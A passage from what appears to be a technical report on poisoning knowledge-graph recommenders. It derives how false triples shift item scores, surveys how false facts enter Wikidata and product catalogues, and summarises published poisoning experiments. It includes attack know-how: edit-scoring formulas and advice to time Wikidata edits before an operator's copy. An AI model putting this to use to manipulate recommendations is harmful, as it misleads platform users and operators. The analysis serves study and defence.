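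| Book-Crossing | 3.0 | 24.8% | 3,377 |

If all triples had equal weight, one false triple would influence an average book about seven times as much as an average film. The number of triples per item varies within each dataset, though, and an obscure film may have far fewer than 29.

Experiments outside recommendation support the importance of degree. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-evaluated seven attacks on models that classify graph nodes. High-degree nodes were much harder to attack, with error rates of 5% to 28% even without a defence. Many earlier experiments targeted few such nodes, which made the attacks look more effective.

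A high-degree node can still be vulnerable. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports a case in which changing one edge caused a node with 12 neighbours to be misclassified, even though every node within two hops belonged to the same class. A small shift can change a classifier's answer if the node is close to a decision boundary, and it can change a recommended list if two items have nearly equal scores.

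### Triples several hops away

An attacker can also attach the false triple to one of the item's neighbours. In a two-layer model, the triple changes the neighbour's representation, which then changes the item's. Each averaging step multiplies the effect by the weight of the link it passes through.

Suppose a director has nine triples, one for each of nine films, and each film has two neighbours. A false triple links the director to an entity whose first coordinate is 1.3 higher than the average of the director's existing neighbours. This shifts the director's representation by 1.3/10 = 0.13. The director has a weight of 1/2 in each film's representation, so each film's score for the user (1, 0) rises by 0.065. If the false triple instead linked one film directly to an entity 1.3 higher than the average of that film's neighbours, the film's score would rise by 1.3/3 = 0.433.

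However, the indirect route reaches all nine films, and their increases sum to 0.585. In general, if a director has D films with n neighbours each, the total shift is D/(D + 1) times (x − m)/n, which barely depends on D once D is large. A false triple about a well-known entity therefore spreads its effect over many items. This does little to promote any one of them but could suit an attacker who wants to promote a whole catalogue.

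In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of the multiplication rule. They measure node y's influence on node x by how sensitive x's final representation is to changes in y's input features. In a network with k averaging layers, y's share of the total influence on x equals, on average, the probability that a random walk of k steps from x ends at y. At each step the walk moves to a random neighbour or stays where it is, so its probability contains a factor of roughly 1/degree for every node it leaves. The proof assumes that all paths through the nonlinear functions are equally likely to be active. Xu and colleagues add that models with attention resemble a biased walk, which is more likely to follow heavily weighted links.

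Models that treat the graph as undirected, such as KGCN, also spread the effect in the other direction. A false triple that connects an obscure film to a famous director makes the film a neighbour of the director. With two layers, the film slightly changes the representations of the director's real films.

Attackers may accept the weaker effect of indirect changes because these are harder to find. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, tried to make chosen facts look less plausible to models such as TransE. Their direct attacks could add 8 triples per fact on one graph and 6 on another, while their attacks through neighbouring entities could add 60 and 20. Checking only the facts about the target would not reveal the indirect additions. A defender would also have to check the surrounding entities, whose number grows exponentially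 with the number of hops from the target.

### Sampling some of the neighbours

When neighbours have equal weights, KGCN's random sampling of K neighbours does not change the expected shift from a false neighbour, because a random sample has the same expected average as the full set. This is true even for well-connected items, whose samples will often miss the false neighbour.

Take the film with 20 true neighbours and one false one, and let K be 4. For simplicity, suppose all the true neighbours have a first coordinate of 0.2. The false neighbour enters the sample with probability 4/21, or 19%. When it does, the average is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.5)/4 = 0.525, and the score is 0.725. Otherwise the score stays at 0.40. The expected score is

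0.40 + (4/21) × 0.325 = 0.46

just as it is without sampling. The variance is different. Chen, Zhu and Song (2017), in *Stochastic Training of Graph Convolutional Networks with Variance Reduction*, derive it for samples without repetition. For an average of K out of N neighbours, their result becomes

variance = (σ²/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(N − 1))

where σ² is the variance among all N neighbours. In the example this gives 0.0163, a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0 when the model averages all 21 neighbours. If a competing film scores 0.60, the attack never succeeds with the full average but succeeds in 19% of samples. A system that draws a new sample for each request would show the film intermittently, while one that draws a single sample and keeps it would give the attacker one chance in five.

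The equality holds only for simple averages. If the false relation has a weight of e to 1 and the softmax covers only the sampled neighbours, the expected shift is 0.118 with sampling and 0.156 without. Chen and colleagues also note that applying a nonlinear function after averaging makes the expected output differ from the output for the full set.

### Adding, deleting and relabelling

The same algebra covers other changes to the graph. For an item with n equally weighted neighbours and average m:

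| Change | Shift in the average | Score of the two-neighbour film |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neighbour x | (x − m)/(n + 1) | 0.83 |
| Delete a neighbour y | (m − y)/(n − 1) | 0.30 or 0.50, depending on the neighbour |
| Replace a neighbour y with x | (x − y)/n | 1.00 or 1.10, depending on the neighbour |
| Change only the relation | 0 | 0.40 |

Deleting a triple leaves a smaller denominator than adding one, but it gives the attacker less choice because the result must still be an average of true neighbours. If all the neighbours are alike, deleting one has no effect. Adding a triple lets the attacker choose from every entity in the graph. Replacing a triple combines deletion and addition, and has the largest effect here.

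Changing only the relation in a triple can affect the score in models that use relations. In KGCN, giving the neighbour (0.3, 0.5) a relation with a weight of e to 1 raises the film's score to only 0.45, because the neighbour's vector stays the same. In KGIN, a new relation also changes the vector that the neighbour contributes.

Research on other graph models mostly finds that adding edges is a more effective attack than deleting them. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* reports that adding one edge changed the classification of more nodes than deleting one. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) also finds adding edges more effective, although attacks on some defended models relied more on deleting them.

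For knowledge-graph embeddings, by contrast, deleting triples did more damage than adding them. On a graph of word relationships, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues deleted one triple per target fact and reduced the share of correct entities that TransE ranked in its top ten from 70% to 26%. Adding six triples reduced it only to 53%. The aim of the attack probably explains the difference. Deleting supporting facts can effectively make a true fact look implausible, whereas promoting an item usually requires adding a connection the item lacks.

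An attacker can also add triples that exploit patterns among relations. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes an attack that adds two decoy triples, (h, r₁, t*) and (t*, r₂, t′), to weaken a true triple (h, r, t). In TransE, for example, if r₁ + r₂ ≈ r, fitting the two decoys can push h + r towards t′ and away from t, although neither decoy contains r.

### Evasion and retraining

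In an evasion attack, all the embeddings stay fixed and the formulas above apply directly to the simplified model. A change to the graph can affect KGCN at once if KGCN looks up neighbours for each request, but the change cannot affect CKE until the next training run. The false neighbour must be an entity that already has a trained embedding.

Retraining also changes the embeddings, and the film's own may adjust first. In the example, the false triple raised the neighbours' contribution by 0.433. If many users with embeddings like (1, 0) have shown little interest in the film, training can offset this increase by lowering the first coordinate of the film's embedding from 0.2 to −0.23. If the film has few recorded interactions, there is less data to drive this correction. However, KGCN also trains on negative examples drawn at random from the items a user hasn't chosen, which can lower the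 score of a film nobody has watched.

The relation embedding can change too, and this affects other items. If r is the false triple's relation, the derivative of the score with respect to the user's value for r is

a(u · x − u · m′)

where a is the false neighbour's weight and m′ is the average that includes it. In the example this is (1.5 − 0.633)/3 = 0.29. When training tries to lower the film's score for this user, it therefore reduces the value of the relation. The same relation embedding applies to every other triple with that label. If the false triple names a director, the user's recommendations now depend slightly less on directors in general.

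One triple is unlikely to change a relation's embedding much, because a typical relation appears in hundreds or thousands of other triples. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues made the same point about Freebase, which had over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types, so they attacked entity embeddings instead.

For CKE, a one-number version shows what determines the shift after retraining. Suppose k interactions pull an item's embedding e towards a, and n triples pull it towards p₁, …, p_n. Training minimises

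k(e − a)² + λ Σ (e − p_j)²

Adding a false triple that pulls towards p shifts the best value of e by

λ(p − e)/(k + λ(n + 1))

With λ = 0.1 and two true triples, an item without interactions moves a third of the way to p, as in the neighbour average. An item with ten interactions moves 1% of the way. This calculation leaves out the corrupted triples and changes to other embeddings, but it shows that interactions, as well as true triples, can dilute a false one. In evasion against KGCN, the formula does not include the number of interactions.

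#### Can attention discount the false neighbour?

A model with attention might learn to give the false neighbour less weight. Fountoulakis and Levi (2022), in *Graph Attention Retrospective*, studied this on random graphs with edges within and between classes. When the classes had clearly different features, attention could tell the two kinds of edge apart and greatly reduce the weight of the unimportant ones. When the features overlapped too much, no attention mechanism could do this. If this carries over to recommenders, attention can most easily discount false neighbours that are far from the true ones, which would otherwise shift the average most. A plausible false neighbour is harder to discount but shifts the average less.

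KGCN has a more basic limitation, because its weights depend only on the user and the relation. *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (2022) shows that attention using edge information helps when that information cleanly separates the two kinds of edge, but that most of the weights are nearly uniform when it is noisy. A false "directed by" triple has the same label as a true one, so KGCN can give it less weight only by giving all "directed by" triples less weight. KGAT can distinguish between tails, but its loss on triples tends to increase the false neighbour's attention weight.

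Results from node classification suggest that retraining often fails to undo the damage. After one change to the graph, the best attack in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues caused errors on 27.8% of target nodes when the model stayed fixed and 32.5% when it was retrained on the altered graph, averaged over three datasets and four undefended models. Retraining helped when models had defences. The same attack's average error rate on those models was 32.2% without retraining and 23.6% with it.

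### From the formula to trained models

The equations show which items are more exposed, but the size of the effect in a trained model depends on the learned embeddings. If all the neighbours in the example had embeddings a tenth as large, the false triple would raise the score by 0.043 instead of 0.433. The trained matrix and nonlinear function can also shrink or enlarge the shift, and its effect on the recommended list depends on the scores of competing items.

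In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, scrambling the graph often did not reduce accuracy. One explanation is that neighbours contribute little to the scores in some trained models, in which case a targeted false triple would also have little effect. Another is that the errors were random. If random false neighbours have the same average inner product with a user as true ones, their expected effect on the score is zero, and the effects of several on the same item partly cancel out. An attacker can choose several false neighbours that all shift the score in the same direction.

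### Comparison with interaction-only models

The effect of fake users on matrix factorisation follows from a formula that Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, use to separate changes in user embeddings from changes in item embeddings. With the user embeddings fixed, the best embedding for item j is

q_j = (Σ p_i p_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ p_i r_ij

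where the sums cover the users who rated the item and I is the identity matrix. Fake users who rate the item add terms to both sums. With the item embeddings fixed, by contrast, genuine users' embeddings do not change at all, because each depends only on that user's own ratings.

In this formula, as in a neighbour average, fake ratings have less effect when there are more genuine ones. If every user has the one-number embedding 1 and λ is negligible, q_j is simply the item's average rating. Ten genuine ratings of 0.2 and ten fake ratings of 1 give 0.60, but with 1,000 genuine ratings the result is 0.21. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, obtain a corresponding result for small changes to a fake rating. The item's embedding changes by (λI + Σ p_i p_iᵀ)⁻¹p_f per unit change in the rating, where p_f is the fake user's embedding,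 and this effect generally shrinks as more people rate the item.

The ratings that matter most come from users like those the attacker wants to reach. Shams and Leith found that items with few ratings in the target group were especially vulnerable. Their fake users gave the target item the highest rating and rated other items much as the group did. The attacker needed to know the group's average ratings, but not the model's parameters.

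In an interaction-graph model, a fake user can become one of the item's neighbours, and the (x − m)/(n + 1) formula applies again. Wang and colleagues describe two attacks, GraphAttack and GSPAttack, that choose false interactions to exploit this kind of propagation. Low-degree items are exposed in both kinds of graph, but degree is the number of users in an interaction graph and the number of triples in a knowledge graph, so a film with thousands of viewers can still be exposed in the knowledge graph if it has only two triples.

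| | Fake users in an interaction-only model | False triples in a knowledge-graph recommender |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must falsify | Accounts and their histories | Facts about the item or a nearby entity |
| Parameters that move | The item's embedding and, through it, those of genuine users | None in evasion; after retraining, those of the item, its neighbours and the relation |
| What dilutes the effect | Genuine interactions with the item | True triples and, after retraining, interactions |
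| Users reached | Mainly those who resemble the fake users | Mainly those whose embeddings resemble the false neighbour's, especially if they weigh its relation heavily |
| Other items affected | Those the fake users also rate, and similar items | Those that share entities or relations with the false triple |
| Cold-start item | Fake interactions may be almost its only data | The false triple competes mainly with a few true ones |
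| What a detector of odd user behaviour can find | The fake accounts, unless they imitate genuine users well | Nothing, as no account is involved |

Adding a knowledge graph exposes a recommender to false triples, but the triples may also soften the effect of fake users. In the one-number version of CKE, one fake interaction that pulls towards b shifts the item's embedding by (b − e)/(k + 1 + λn). For a new item with no genuine interactions and λ = 0.1, the embedding moves 83% of the way to b if the item has two triples, but only a third of the way if it has 20. With no triples and no penalty on large values, it moves all the way.

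The two attacks also leave different traces. Platforms can look for accounts with unusual histories, so Li and colleagues developed a method to make fake users' ratings resemble normal behaviour. A false triple needs no such disguise in the interaction data, because it connects the item to an entity whose embedding already reflects the choices of genuine users. A defender therefore has to look for the error in the graph.

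## How false data enters real knowledge graphs

To falsify a triple, an attacker needs a way to write to the graph. Recommender operators take facts from public graphs, attributes that sellers enter, and programs that extract facts from text. They then match catalogue items to entities, and a wrong match gives an item another entity's facts.

People also enter false data for different reasons. Errors are honest mistakes, while vandalism is deliberate damage, often done as a joke. Commercial manipulation means adding falsehoods that earn someone money, such as an attribute that makes a product turn up in more searches. Jokes tend to be conspicuous, but someone who profits from a false fact has a reason to make it plausible.

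| Source | Who can write to it | Main checks | Typical false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public graph | Almost anyone | Volunteers, helped by software that scores edits | Vandalism, mistaken merges |
| Seller-supplied attributes | Each seller, for its own products | Automatic tests of consistency | Careless entries, misuse of fields to sell more |
| Automatic extraction | The operator and, indirectly, anyone whose text the program reads | Automatic cleaning, human review of samples | Misread text, wrong merges |
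| Entity linking | The operator's matching program | A second identifier, such as a film's IMDb number | True facts about a different thing |

### Public graphs

Wikidata is a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit much as they edit Wikipedia. *MeKB-Rec* (2023) describes a recommender that uses Wikidata for its facts about items, and search engines and voice assistants use it too. In 2017 a vandal changed the entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem were told "Despacito", a pop song. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) recounts this case and reports that Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to check one by one.

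The best-known measurement of Wikidata vandalism comes from *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017), which covers about 82.7 million manual edits from October 2012 to June 2016. It counts an edit as vandalism if an editor undid it with "rollback", a tool for removing vandalism that only privileged editors can use. In total, 198,147 edits (0.24%) met this definition, and a manual review suggested that 86% of them really were vandalism.

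That rate counts only the vandalism that editors caught. Heindorf and colleagues estimate that about 1% of all the edits, some 800,000, were vandalism that nobody had rolled back. If so, rollback caught fewer than one in five cases of vandalism. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the paper they expect only about 0.2% of a random sample of edits to be vandalism.

Not all of these edits changed triples. Names and descriptions attracted more vandalism. Editors rolled back 0.60% of edits to them, compared with 0.15% of edits to the part of an entry that contains its facts and its links to Wikipedia. Vandalism of names fell around April 2015, when a website redesign made it less obvious how to edit them, which suggests that many vandals were casual visitors. A false name can still harm a recommender that matches items to entities by title, even if the triples are unchanged.

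*Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) tries to separate malice from error. Among reverted edits by users without trusted status, 68% appeared to be intentional vandalism and 92% were at least damaging, so about a quarter did damage without clear intent. None of the reverted merges, in which an editor combines two entries into one, appeared to be vandalism, although many were honest mistakes. Heindorf and colleagues point out that these percentages come from a review of only 100 edits. Neither study measures commercial manipulation, and counting reverts would miss any plausible falsehood that helps a seller and is never reverted.

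Trokhymovych and colleagues studied edits from September 2021 to September 2023. They kept every reverted edit but only about five unreverted edits for each one, so their dataset can be used to compare kinds of edits but not to estimate how common vandalism is. Editors reverted 35% of the deletions in the dataset but only 11% of the additions. Edits to entries about people were reverted at a 46% higher rate than edits to other entries, which matters for films, books and music because directors, authors and performers connect many items. Vandalism of text in languages other than English lasted more than twice as long as vandalism of English text.

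#### Checks on Wikidata edits

Some heavily used Wikidata entries have semi-protection, which blocks edits from anonymous users and very new accounts. On Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, a contributor noted that administrators had been reluctant to protect even common entries for long, because many Wikipedia contributors lack established Wikidata accounts and would be unable to link new articles. Wikidata nevertheless adopted a protection policy for highly used entries in 2019. The policy leaves obscure entries with few triples open to these edits, and one false neighbour has the most weight in such entries.

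For everything else, volunteers rely on software to decide which edits to inspect. Trokhymovych and colleagues developed a model that turns each changed triple into a short text, assesses it with a language model, and combines the result with information about the editor, such as account age. To find 99% of the reverted edits in their test data, volunteers would have to inspect 29% of all edits, compared with 55% under the previous system. The model was trained on past reverts, so it is best suited to the kinds of false edit that volunteers already notice.

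The foundation put this model into production in November 2025. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, an early version had an AUC of 0.899 on edits an expert had labelled, below the research model's 0.934, mainly because it looked up entity names incorrectly. Engineers closed the gap before launch. Since 15 July 2026 the foundation has also published a live stream of scores for Wikidata edits, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions* describes. The stream gives each edit a probability of being reverted but does not revert edits.

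Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, attaches the score to the Wikidata records it supplies. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata* specifies that a record should be sent without a score if the scoring service fails. A recommender operator that buys these records could use the score to hold back suspicious changes, but has to choose the threshold itself.

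### Attributes that sellers enter

Online shops get most of their product facts from sellers. *AutoKnow* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2020) describes Amazon's system for building a graph of more than a billion product facts, which the company has used in search and on product pages. According to the paper, publishers supply structured data for films and books, but retailers mostly describe their products in titles and free text, and some misuse the structured fields to sell more. These retailers have legitimate access, so they can manipulate the data without fake accounts or a break-in.

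Many false attributes are careless mistakes. *Knowledge Cleaning* gives the example of a door curtain whose colour and scent are both listed as "90cm X 210cm". *PGE* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Amazon, where the catalogue lists the flavour of some "Spicy Queso" bean chips as "Cheddar". Because the flavour is a node in the graph, this mistake links the chips directly to "Cheddar" and places them two hops from every cheddar-flavoured product.

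Sellers can enter almost any value for a product's attributes. *Towards Open-World Product Attribute Mining* (2023) reports that the product profiles it studied had no restrictions on attribute values and lacked 80–90% of the values people could identify for the products. A false value has more influence because there are so few true neighbours to dilute it.

The usual way to check for false data is to look for inconsistency. A program can compare a value with other values of the same attribute, with the product's other attributes, or with patterns in the whole graph. The curtain fails because a scent is not normally a measurement, and the chips fail because the title contradicts the flavour. A seller who puts the same plausible falsehood in both the title and the flavour field would pass these two tests.

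Published figures on product data are mostly improvements after cleaning:

- Dong and colleagues report that AutoKnow raised the precision of Amazon's structured data by 7.6% on average. They also report a fall in the defect rate of up to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, then, at least 68% of the entries were defective to begin with, though a defect may be a missing value and not a false one.
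- Ceker, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Using Brand Knowledge Bases and LLM Agents*, corrected part of a retailer's catalogue using brands' own product records. Human experts judged the results, and the accuracy of key attributes rose by 39.4%. The starting accuracy is not given, but since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 72% if the rise is relative and 61% if it is in percentage points. At least 28% of these attributes were therefore wrong or missing. Differences in wording may account for some of them, because the method prefers a brand's terms, such as "neon berry breeze" for a purple shoe.

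Cheng and colleagues had three crowd workers check each of several thousand flavour and scent triples from Amazon. About half the labels were "incorrect", but this is not an error rate for the graph because the triples were test data for an error detector. The published counts of correct and incorrect labels also add up to more than the stated total.

### Extraction from text

An operator can fill gaps in a knowledge graph by extracting facts from web pages and product descriptions. Amazon Science's *Ceres* reports that one of the company's systems raised the accuracy of fully automatic extraction from semi-structured pages from just over 60% to just over 90%. At 90% accuracy, one extracted triple in ten is false. If errors are independent, an item with four extracted triples has a 34% chance of at least one false neighbour, and an item with 30 has a 96% chance. The expected share of false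 neighbours is 10% in both cases, but the actual share varies much more among items with few triples.

Errors in real knowledge graphs are often not independent. *AutoPKG* (2026) describes a system that builds a product graph step by step, deciding whether each new value gets its own node or joins an existing one. If it wrongly merges two concepts, every product attached to either becomes a neighbour of the combined node. The system also uses the existing graph when processing later products, so an early mistake can affect later decisions. Inconsistent specifications, poor images and text in mixed languages also introduce false facts.

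When a knowledge graph is built from text, people who write that text can affect the graph without access to it. Researchers have tested attacks that plant false statements in text for a graph builder to extract.

### Matching items to entities

A recommender can receive false facts even from a graph with only true triples if a catalogue item is linked to the wrong entity. In *KB4Rec*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2018) linked three standard datasets to Freebase. They searched for entities with the same title as the item, then chose among them using the IMDb number for films, the artist's name for music and the writer's name for books. They discarded about a thousand items in each domain that remained ambiguous.

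| Dataset | Items | Linked items | Share linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-20M | 27,279 | 25,982 | 95.2% |
| LFM-1b (music) | 6,479,700 | 1,254,923 | 19.4% |
| Amazon book | 2,330,066 | 109,671 | 4.7% |

These percentages measure coverage, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many links were wrong. Matching musicians by name can produce wrong links because two musicians can share a name, whereas an IMDb number identifies one film. Popular items and older films were more likely to have a link, so the cold-start items that most need facts from the graph are often the hardest to link.

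MeKB-Rec uses a simpler rule. It matches a name in the item's text to the entity that name most often refers to in existing hyperlinks. If 95% of links with the text "Avatar" lead to James Cameron's film, a little-known film of the same name will be matched to Cameron's film every time, unless other words in the name distinguish them.

A wrong link does more damage than a single false triple, because true triples cannot dilute it. In the simplified KGCN, it replaces the average of the item's neighbours, m, with the other entity's average, m′. The shift is m′ − m, however many true neighbours the item has. Checking the triples would not reveal the error, because each triple is true of the entity it describes and the error is in the link function.

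### Documented incidents

There is little public evidence that false triples have changed the output of a deployed knowledge-graph recommender. The closest cases come from music streaming, where which artist performed a song is the kind of fact a knowledge graph stores.

Lopatto (2024), in *Not even Spotify is safe from AI slop*, describes finding a fake album credited to the band HEALTH in Release Radar, Spotify's personalised selection of new music. It was one of three that appeared under the band's name that weekend. Michigan Public (2025) reports AI-generated songs on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989, and similar cases involving the electronic musician Sophie and the disbanded group Uncle Tupelo. It attributes such uploads to people trying to make quick money from the artists' reputations.

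In a statement quoted in TIME's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026), Spotify acknowledged that music had been appearing on the wrong artist pages across streaming services and that easily produced AI tracks had made this worse. Spotify now lets artists review releases before they go live.

In Lopatto's case, a false fact about an item changed what a real service recommended. Neighbour aggregation may not have been responsible, since a service could produce the same result by looking up new releases from artists a listener already plays.

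The lack of a clearer case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Operators seldom publish successful attacks, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a recommender uses a knowledge graph. An odd film recommendation is also harder to identify as an error than "Despacito" as a national anthem, because there is no right answer to compare it with. Accuracy metrics may not reveal that an attacker has promoted an item. An operator that finds a false triple still has to recompute the rankings without it, and perhaps retrain the model, to learn whether the triple affected them.

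### Frozen graphs in research

Most published experiments do not reproduce this flow of edits and corrections, because their datasets contain a fixed set of facts. Freebase shut down on 31 August 2016, so researchers use its last public release. Other early studies, including the one that introduced RippleNet, used facts from Satori, a private Microsoft graph. If an experimenter adds false triples to a copy of these facts, no volunteer will remove them before training.

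A false triple in a live public graph reaches the recommender only if it is still there when the operator copies the data. If the triple stays up for s days and the operator takes a copy every T days, a randomly timed edit has an s/T chance of being copied, provided s is less than T. With monthly copies, the chance is 0.8% for vandalism that lasts six hours and 23% for a plausible falsehood that lasts a week. An attacker who knows the schedule can make this much more likely by editing just before the copy. The recommender then keeps the false triple until the next copy, even if volunteers correct the public graph within the hour.

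Frozen graphs also keep the mistakes they had when editing stopped. The "clean" graph in an experiment therefore already contains some false triples, and the experiment measures the effect of adding more.

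## Experiments that poison the graph on purpose

Direct tests of graph poisoning on recommenders are rare. Most experiments attack other systems that use triples, such as models that predict missing facts or language models that look up facts. The results carry over to recommenders only in part, because the attacked systems have no interaction data to counteract a false fact. Most also measure lost accuracy rather than how much exposure an item gets.

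### Promoting an item in a recommender

Wu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Poisoning attacks against knowledge graph-based recommendation systems using deep reinforcement learning*, attacked a recommender by adding and deleting triples in its knowledge graph. They wanted the recommender, once trained on the altered graph, to show one chosen item to as many people as possible:

choose an altered graph G′ to maximise the number of users who are shown the target item after training on G′

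Trying every possible G′ is infeasible. With 10,000 entities and 10 relations, there are a billion possible triples, and testing the exact effect of even one requires retraining the recommender. Wu and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Their model takes the current recommendations and the target item, estimates the effects of different additions and deletions, and assembles a combination of edits. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022), which introduced KGAttack, also uses reinforcement learning and a knowledge graph, but to design fake users rather than falsify triples.

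Wu and colleagues ran the attack on a film dataset and a dataset of investment funds. They report in their abstract that it improved an item's position in the recommendation list, but they don't give the size of the improvement, the number of edited triples or the recommender under attack there. The result supports the claim that false facts can promote an item, but without those figures we can't tell how much effort this takes. A better position also doesn't necessarily mean more exposure, since an item that rises from 900th to 300th place for every user still appears in nobody's top ten.

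*Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and Noia, 2025) altered item tags and descriptions, rather than triples, in a recommender that uses retrieval-augmented generation. It found popular items easier to manipulate than obscure ones. This does not directly conflict with the neighbour-average formula's prediction that items with few triples are the most exposed. Popularity depends on interactions rather than triples, and changing a description does not add a neighbour to an average. An obscure item may also start so low in the ranking that even a large rise in its score does not bring it into the recommendation list.

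### Making chosen facts look false

Researchers usually test knowledge-graph embeddings by link prediction. The model receives a triple with its head or tail missing, such as (Avatar, directed by, ?), and ranks all the entities as possible answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used two graphs, FB15K, which comes from Freebase, and WN18, which contains relations between words. They drew 100 facts at random from each graph's test set and tried to make the models rank the correct answers lower.

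The attack first finds the direction in which an entity's embedding e has to move for the target fact to lose plausibility fastest. It then gives each possible edit a score:

deletion score = f(e, r, t) − λ₁ f(e + ε, r, t)

addition score = λ₂ f(e + ε, r, t) − λ₃ f(e, r, t)

Here f is the plausibility of a triple, ε is the desired shift, and the λs are weights. The best triples to delete are plausible now but would be implausible after the shift, and the reverse is true of the best triples to add.

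For example, in a version of TransE with one-number embeddings, plausibility is −|e + r − t|, so a triple pulls e towards t − r. Suppose e is 0, the attacker wants it at −0.5, and all the weights are 1. A true triple that pulls e towards 0 has a deletion score of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. A true triple that pulls e towards −0.4 has a deletion score of −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the attacker leaves it in place. A false triple that pulls e towards −0.5 has an addition score of 0.5. The attacker needs the trained embeddings to compute these scores, so this is a white-box attack.

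The table gives the share of correct entities that TransE ranked in its top ten after retraining. Indirect edits change facts about neighbouring entities.

| Graph | Edits per target fact | No attack | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | 8 direct additions | 49% | 46% | 42% |
| FB15K | 4 direct deletions | 49% | 54% | 37% |
| FB15K | 60 indirect additions | 49% | 50% | 47% |
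| FB15K | 20 indirect deletions | 49% | 50% | 44% |
| WN18 | 6 direct additions | 70% | 68% | 53% |
| WN18 | 1 direct deletion | 70% | 71% | 26% |
| WN18 | 20 indirect additions | 70% | 71% | 67% |
| WN18 | 5 indirect deletions | 70% | 74% | 68% |

The largest drop was in RESCAL, a model that represents each relation by a matrix. Deleting one triple per target fact on WN18 reduced its share from 72% to 5%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the greater damage on WN18 to its having fewer facts per entity, which agrees with the dilution formulas. They also found diminishing returns, because the attack makes the most effective edits first. A laptop needed only 3.4 seconds to choose the direct additions for one fact and 0.13 seconds to choose the deletions.

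These percentages are noisy because each graph has only 100 target facts. Deleting random triples raised the FB15K figure by five points, so a change of two or three points in a single row may be due to chance. The indirect attacks probably do have a small effect, since they lowered the share for all three models on both graphs, with additions and with deletions, whereas random indirect edits raised it about as often as they lowered it.

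#### The effect of interaction data

CKE and KGAT both include a loss based on TransR, another of the models in this experiment, so similar edits should move their entity embeddings too. But interactions also pull on those embeddings. In the one-number version of CKE, an item has k interactions and n triples, and λ is the weight of the triples. Deleting a triple that pulls towards p shifts the item's embedding e by

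λ(e − p)/(k + λ(n − 1))

Link prediction corresponds to k = 0, an item with no interactions. If that item has two triples, deleting one moves its embedding all the way to the value that best fits the other. With ten interactions and λ = 0.1, the embedding moves only 1% of the distance between e and p. The drop on WN18 is therefore a better guide to cold-start items than to popular ones.

The attack also differs from promotion in its aim, which is to make a fact about an item less plausible. In CKE, an item's score rises fastest when its embedding moves in the direction of the user's embedding, which may be quite different from the direction that makes the fact least plausible. An attack could succeed completely at link prediction without changing the item's place in any recommended list.

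### Degrading predictions across the whole graph

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, studied an attacker who wants to make a model's predictions worse in general and does not know which facts the test will include. Their method first learns logical rules from the graph, such as "if X was born in Z, and Z is located in Y, then X was born in Y". The deletion attack removes triples that the most reliable rules predict. The addition attack takes the least reliable rules, swaps one relation for another that often occurs with the same entities, and adds triples that follow from the resulting false rules.

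They deleted or added triples equal in number to 10% of the training graph, or about 27,000 edits on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR. These are later datasets from the same sources as FB15K and WN18. The table gives, for three of their seven models, the percentage of test triples ranked in the top ten.

| Model and graph | No attack | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
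|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, FB15k-237 | 48.2 | 45.4 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| TransE, WN18RR | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| CompGCN, FB15k-237 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| CompGCN, WN18RR | 53.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| RNNLogic, FB15k-237 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 38.1 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| RNNLogic, WN18RR | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |

CompGCN is the most relevant of the three because it aggregates neighbours, as KGCN and KGAT do. False triples hardly affected it, and the rule-based ones did slightly less harm than random ones. Deleting facts did more damage. On FB15k-237, random deletion was almost as harmful as rule-based deletion, so most of the drop from rule-based deletion came from losing a tenth of the facts, not from which facts were lost. RNNLogic, which learns rules, had the largest drop from rule-based deletion on both graphs.

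CompGCN's tolerance of added triples does not mean that a single item would be safe. An average entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 37 training triples, and adding 10% more triples evenly across the graph gives it fewer than four more. A seller would instead concentrate false triples on one product, which would barely change a measure averaged over all the test triples.

The choice of attack also depends on the aim. Zhao and colleagues adapted two attacks designed to target chosen facts to their general setting by using random training triples as the targets. On WN18RR, deleting the triples these attacks selected damaged TransE less than deleting random triples.

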